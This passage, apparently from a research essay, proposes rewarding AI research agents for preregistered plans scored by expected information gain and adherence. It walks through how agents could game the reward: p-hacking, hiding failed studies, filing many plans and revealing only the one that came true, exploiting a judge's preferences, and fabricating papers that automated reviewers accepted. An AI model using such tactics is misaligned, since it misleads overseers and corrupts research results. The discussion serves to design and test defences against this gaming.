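| 3. Design score | A judge scores the plan before anyone knows the results | Registered reports, Goel and colleagues; scoring a plan by its expected information is a new proposal |
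| 4. Execution | The environment releases reserved data and records every command | Wei and colleagues |
| 5. Adherence check | A second judge compares the plan, the log and the paper | Stage 2 review, Falck and colleagues |
| 6. Reward | The agent earns its design score multiplied by its adherence score | A new proposal |

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to find out whether removing near-duplicate text from the training data makes a small language model more accurate. During exploration, the agent trains a few models on one collection of documents and tries whatever it likes. Nothing it finds at this stage earns a reward. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) explains that if a system repeatedly sees its scores on the test data while it refines and selects studies, rewarding it for those scores can end up rewarding it for looking good on that data.

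The agent then files a plan in which it predicts that removing duplicates will raise accuracy by at least one point and gives the probability of each possible result. It also names the statistical test, the number of training runs needed for 90 percent power, and the conclusion it will draw from a null result. As an outcome-neutral check, the agent will train some models on extra data, which should raise accuracy if the measurement works. Filing the plan takes one automatic request to a registry. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes filing a plan for every hypothesis that an AI system generates, because an agent that skipped such an easy step would be skipping it deliberately.

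The judge comments on the plan, the agent revises it once, and the judge sets the final score. The environment then releases documents and random seeds that the agent has never used.

The second judge needs the log as well as the paper. Liu and colleagues cite an audit that detected problems in AI-generated research with 53.7 percent accuracy from the manuscripts alone and 81.5 percent with records of the work. To keep this judge from favouring positive results, software could relabel the two groups of models as A and B, so the judge could examine the procedure without knowing which group did better. Code would compare every number in the paper with the log, as it does in CONFIRM.

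### Scoring a plan by its expected information

A good plan describes a study that will teach something whatever its result. One way to measure this is expected information gain, the average amount by which a study should reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is measured in bits. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

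This is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. Let π be the probability that the hypothesis is true before the study, *p*₁ the probability after a significant result, and *p*₀ the probability after a null. Then

expected information = H(π) − [P(significant) × H(*p*₁) + P(null) × H(*p*₀)]

The table works this out for two studies, both with even prior odds and an α of 5 percent.

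| | 90% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a significant result | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| Probability that the hypothesis is true after a significant result | 0.947 | 0.800 |
| Uncertainty left after a significant result | 0.297 bits | 0.722 bits |
| Probability of a null result | 0.525 | 0.875 |
| Probability that the hypothesis is true after a null result | 0.095 | 0.457 |
| Uncertainty left after a null result | 0.454 bits | 0.995 bits |
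| Average uncertainty left | 0.38 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Expected information | 0.62 bits | 0.04 bits |

For the first study, the average uncertainty left is 0.475 × 0.297 + 0.525 × 0.454 = 0.38 bits, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits. The larger study needs about eight times as much data as the smaller one but should provide about 16 times as much information.

The score must be the information a study is expected to provide, not the information its result actually provides. In the larger study, a significant result removes 0.70 bits of uncertainty and a null removes 0.55. In the smaller one, a significant result removes 0.28 bits and a null about 0.005, so a reward for realised information would be over 50 times larger for a positive result, which is almost the same as a bonus for significance.

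Researchers already use expected information to train and guide language models. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a training reward that averages over every hypothesis and outcome in a fixed list. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), methods that picked the next experiment by its expected information learned about 2.5 times as much as the best model given only instructions, though the leading methods tied on one data set. These systems choose among a limited set of experiments. Scoring a free-form research plan is harder because someone has to decide which hypotheses the study is meant to distinguish.

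The calculation also considers only two possibilities, no effect and an effect of the planned size. If removing duplicates raises accuracy by half a point, the study will have less power than the score is based on. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses a fuller measure that adds the information an experiment gives about the type of model to the information it gives about the model's parameters. A similar score for research plans could give credit for estimating the size of an effect as well as detecting it.

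Since the score rises with the size of the study, an agent would always request the largest one allowed. The developer therefore has to set a computing budget or subtract a penalty for the computing used. In the example, a study with 80 percent power would provide 0.48 bits using about three quarters of the data.

### What the agent earns under each rule

The table compares this reward with a bonus of 1 for a significant result and 0 for a null. The two scales differ, so the relevant comparison is which behaviour earns the most under each rule. The figures assume even prior odds and, in the second row, ten independent analyses.

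| What the agent does | Average reward with a significance bonus | Reward from design score × adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one study with 90% power and reports the planned test | 0.475 | 0.62 |
| Runs the same study, tries ten analyses and reports the best | Up to 0.70 | 0.62 if the judge misses it, 0 if the judge catches it |
| Runs one study with 20% power | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Runs eight studies with 20% power and reports the best | 0.58 | 0.04 at most |

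The significance bonus favours large studies over small ones if the agent is honest. But an agent scores higher if it p-hacks the large study, or if it runs eight small studies with the same total amount of data and hides the failures.

Under the proposed rule, the honest large study earns the highest reward. P-hacking can't raise the reward even if nobody notices it, so the adherence check doesn't have to catch every case. An agent that filed and reported all eight small studies separately would earn at most 0.32. If it planned to pool their data in one analysis, that analysis would have about the same power as the large study and earn about the same reward.

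### How the scheme could fail

An agent can earn the full design score for a question whose answer it already knows. It may have found the answer during exploration or read it in a paper during training. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they haven't begun collecting data, but this relies on their honesty. An environment can enforce the same rule by withholding the reserved data from the agent. This corresponds to the fifth of the six levels of bias control that Binney and colleagues reproduce, in which the data exist but a gatekeeper keeps them from the authors.

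Locking the data doesn't remove what the agent knows from other sources. The developer could have a separate copy of the model predict the result, and the judge could use the prediction as the prior probability. If the copy gave the hypothesis a 95 percent chance of being true, the design score for a study with 90 percent power would fall from 0.62 to 0.13. However, a model trained under this rule might learn to report more uncertainty than it has. Lowering the score for what the agent learned in exploration would also reward it for exploring badly. A judge who set the prior before exploration would avoid this problem but would reward some studies whose results were already almost certain.

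A hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date without revealing its contents, so an agent could file 20 plans with different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. The developer should therefore keep the full text of every plan and require the agent to run or withdraw each one before the environment releases any data. CONFIRM corrects for multiple testing using the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's history, and the tests that the software actually ran.

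Agents might also mass-produce plans for the money. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that paying for negative results could encourage institutions to run many meaningless experiments. They propose a deposit that an institution would lose if an audit exposed the practice, and concede that this would favour rich institutions. A developer could subtract points instead of taking a deposit. The information score also discourages exact repeats, because a second copy of the study with 90 percent power adds only about 0.20 bits to the first. An agent could get round this by changing the question slightly, so a judge would have to decide when two questions were effectively the same.

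The information score already discourages safe plans. A hypothesis that is 95 percent likely to be true would earn an average of only 0.13 under it, compared with 0.86 under the significance bonus. But the score doesn't discourage trivial plans whose results are uncertain. A coin toss provides a full bit of information, more than the study of duplicate text, though nobody needs to know the result. To discourage such plans, people would have to choose or weight the questions, and they might be as cautious as any grant panel.

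The information score also discourages risky research. At a prior of 5 percent, a study with 90 percent power earns 0.15, so an agent would rarely test a bold idea that the judge doubted, as Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts for human reviewers. The forecasting record proposed earlier could justify reserving some of the computing budget for such ideas, though the record is least reliable for the most unusual ones.

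The judge's prior could also be wrong because of publication bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap", the difference between the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful and the share that are true or replicate. In one of its estimates, the literature presents 92 percent as successful but only about 36 percent are true or replicate, a gap of 0.56. A language-model judge that used 92 percent as its prior would give a study with 90 percent power a score of 0.20 instead of 0.59. It would undervalue the studies that could correct the literature. Setting the prior from replication rates would help, but most fields don't have them.

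The familiar objection to paying equally for null results is that it rewards careless execution, and the main remedy is again the positive control. If a failed control cancels the reward, and controls succeed 95 percent of the time for careful workers and 50 percent for careless ones, as in the earlier illustration, careful work earns 0.59 on average and careless work earns 0.31. The control has to be about as hard to detect as the effect under study. If the plan concerns a one-point gain in accuracy, doubling the training data would be a poor control, because it might raise accuracy by ten points, which even a sloppy experiment would show. The developer could instead add a small artificial effect to some of the data without telling the agent, but only where someone can alter the data convincingly.

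Agents may also learn to exploit the judge's preferences, as the planner that Goel and colleagues trained did by adding superfluous detail. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and some automated review systems accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some reviewers flagged integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

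The best protection is to give the judge less to decide. Software can calculate the plan's power by simulating the planned analysis, and the formula can compute the score. The judge would supply only the prior and the reference effect, the size of effect the study should be able to detect. The agent can't be allowed to choose either. In CONFIRM, the share of simple claims that passed the power check ranged from 17 to 99 percent as Wei and colleagues varied the reference effect from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, so whoever picks that number largely determines the score.

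Using several models as judges might not make their errors independent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports an experiment in which 12 models proposed new hypotheses based on published papers. On one set of papers, proposals from different companies' models had a similarity score of 0.64, nearly as high as the 0.72 for repeated proposals from the same model. Judging is a different task, but models trained on the same literature could well share blind spots, so a developer would still need people to audit a random sample of plans.

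Finally, a strict adherence check would punish agents for sensible changes, such as changing the planned settings when training runs crash because they need too much memory. Binney and colleagues repeat the saying that a preregistration is "a plan not a prison", and the scheme could allow amendments as long as the agent files them before the environment releases any accuracy scores. The judge would then score the amended plan. An agent that changed its analysis after seeing the scores would keep its full adherence score as long as it also reported the original analysis and labeled the new one exploratory.

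CONFIRM's rules for revising a failed plan are a useful model. The new plan must keep the question, the expected direction, the data sets and the pass criteria, and it can't drop a control variable. The original claim stays withheld, and the software counts every attempt. In one example, CONFIRM withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the analysis didn't account for the version of the image-processing software. The language model added the version to the plan, and the claim held up in new data. But only 17 percent of revisions tested on fresh data passed when the model knew which check had failed, and 7 percent when it knew only that the claim had failed. A judge should therefore accept a change with a good reason but still be sceptical of the new result. The judge will sometimes accept a bad reason, especially if the agent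 writes persuasively.

### When to reward results

Outcome rewards work better than design scores when the metric is easy to compute and measures what the developer wants. If a program has to run faster while producing the same output, for example, a design score would add a judge's errors to a reliable measurement. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that easy code generation usually leads to progress in software because programs have to run, pass tests and meet specifications. In much of empirical science, the equivalent of those tests is a new experiment, a control or an independent replication, and analysing existing data faster doesn't supply one.

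AlphaFold and GNoME illustrate the difference. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a clear standard of success because experiments had already revealed many shapes. GNoME, which proposes crystal structures, used a calculated measure of stability. It predicted 2.2 million structures, of which independent researchers had made 736 by the time of publication. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites an evaluation in which the overwhelming majority of the structures failed a test of novelty, feasibility or usefulness. Stability was easy to calculate, but it is only part of what makes a material valuable.

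Some tasks need both kinds of reward. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to identify a hidden object in Twenty Questions. The model receives one reward for the expected information from each question and another for guessing correctly in as few questions as possible. The information reward provides feedback on every turn but doesn't reflect whether the model has learned enough to guess. The reward for guessing correctly reflects this, but gives little indication of which questions helped.

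Adding a bonus for results to a research reward brings back some of the incentive to p-hack. Suppose that a significant result earns an extra amount *b*. An agent whose planned test has produced a null could try nine more independent analyses, at least one of which would be significant 37 percent of the time even if no effect existed. If the adherence check catches this with probability *q* and cancels the whole reward, p-hacking pays when

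(1 − *q*)(0.62 + 0.37*b*) > 0.62

If the bonus is as large as the design score, the check has to catch at least 27 percent of cases to make p-hacking unprofitable. If the bonus is a tenth of the design score, the check has to catch only about 4 percent. The developer could also pay the bonus only when a second study finds the effect in data the agent never touches. A false positive would pass that test no more than 5 percent of the time, which reduces the p-hacker's chance of a bonus from 37 percent to less than 2 percent. The second study would roughly double the cost of each finding, so it makes sense mainly for results someone intends to use.

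### A test with planted effects

The scheme's main claim is that agents trained on design score and adherence will report fewer false positives than agents trained on a significance bonus, without missing more real effects. A developer can test this only on problems where it is known which effects are real.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Some corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen those tests after looking at the data. The agents were following a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would learn under either reward rule.

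For the new test, the developer would use shuffled data sets, like those proposed earlier for measuring an agent's real α, and add an effect of known size to half of them. Each data set would have an exploration part and a reserved part large enough for 90 percent power. The developer would then train five copies of the same model with the significance bonus and five with the design and adherence scores. Agents in both groups would file plans and work in the same logged environment, so that only the reward differed. The developer would also test some copies without this training as a baseline.

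Each trained agent would analyse 1,000 data sets that it hadn't seen, 500 with a planted effect and 500 without. The developer would compare the agent's main reported finding with the truth. An agent that followed its plans carefully would report about 25 false positives and miss about 50 real effects. About 430 data sets of each kind per rule are enough to detect a rise in false positives from 5 to 10 percent with 80 percent power. The five copies matter because two training runs with the same reward can produce agents that behave differently.

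| Agents trained on design and adherence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 25 false positives and 50 missed effects | They follow their plans and work carefully |
| About 25 false positives and many more than 50 missed effects | They work carelessly, and the positive controls are too easy |
| Many more than 25 false positives | They depart from their plans and the adherence check misses it |
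| High design scores but low power on the actual data | They have learned to exploit the judge |

The developer should also put flaws in some of the data, such as groups that come from different sites. An agent that follows its plan perfectly can still report a false positive if the plan ignores the flaw. Wei and colleagues found that this was the error language-model judges were most likely to miss.

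If the test only assigned questions, it could not show whether the scheme makes agents too cautious. In a second part, each agent would therefore choose which of ten hypotheses to study with a limited budget. The judge would consider some of them unlikely, and the developer would make a few of those true. If the agents trained on design found fewer of these surprising effects than the others did, the scheme's accuracy would have come partly from agents avoiding bold questions.

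The test should also include a less expensive alternative to changing the reward. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent on parts of its data to check whether it favours analyses with good-looking results, then correct the p-value. In their simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to 5 percent. Their method requires no training, but it assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. The developer could apply that correction, or CONFIRM's checks, to the agents trained on the significance bonus. If their errors fell as far as the other group's, changing the reward would be hard to justify on accuracy alone.
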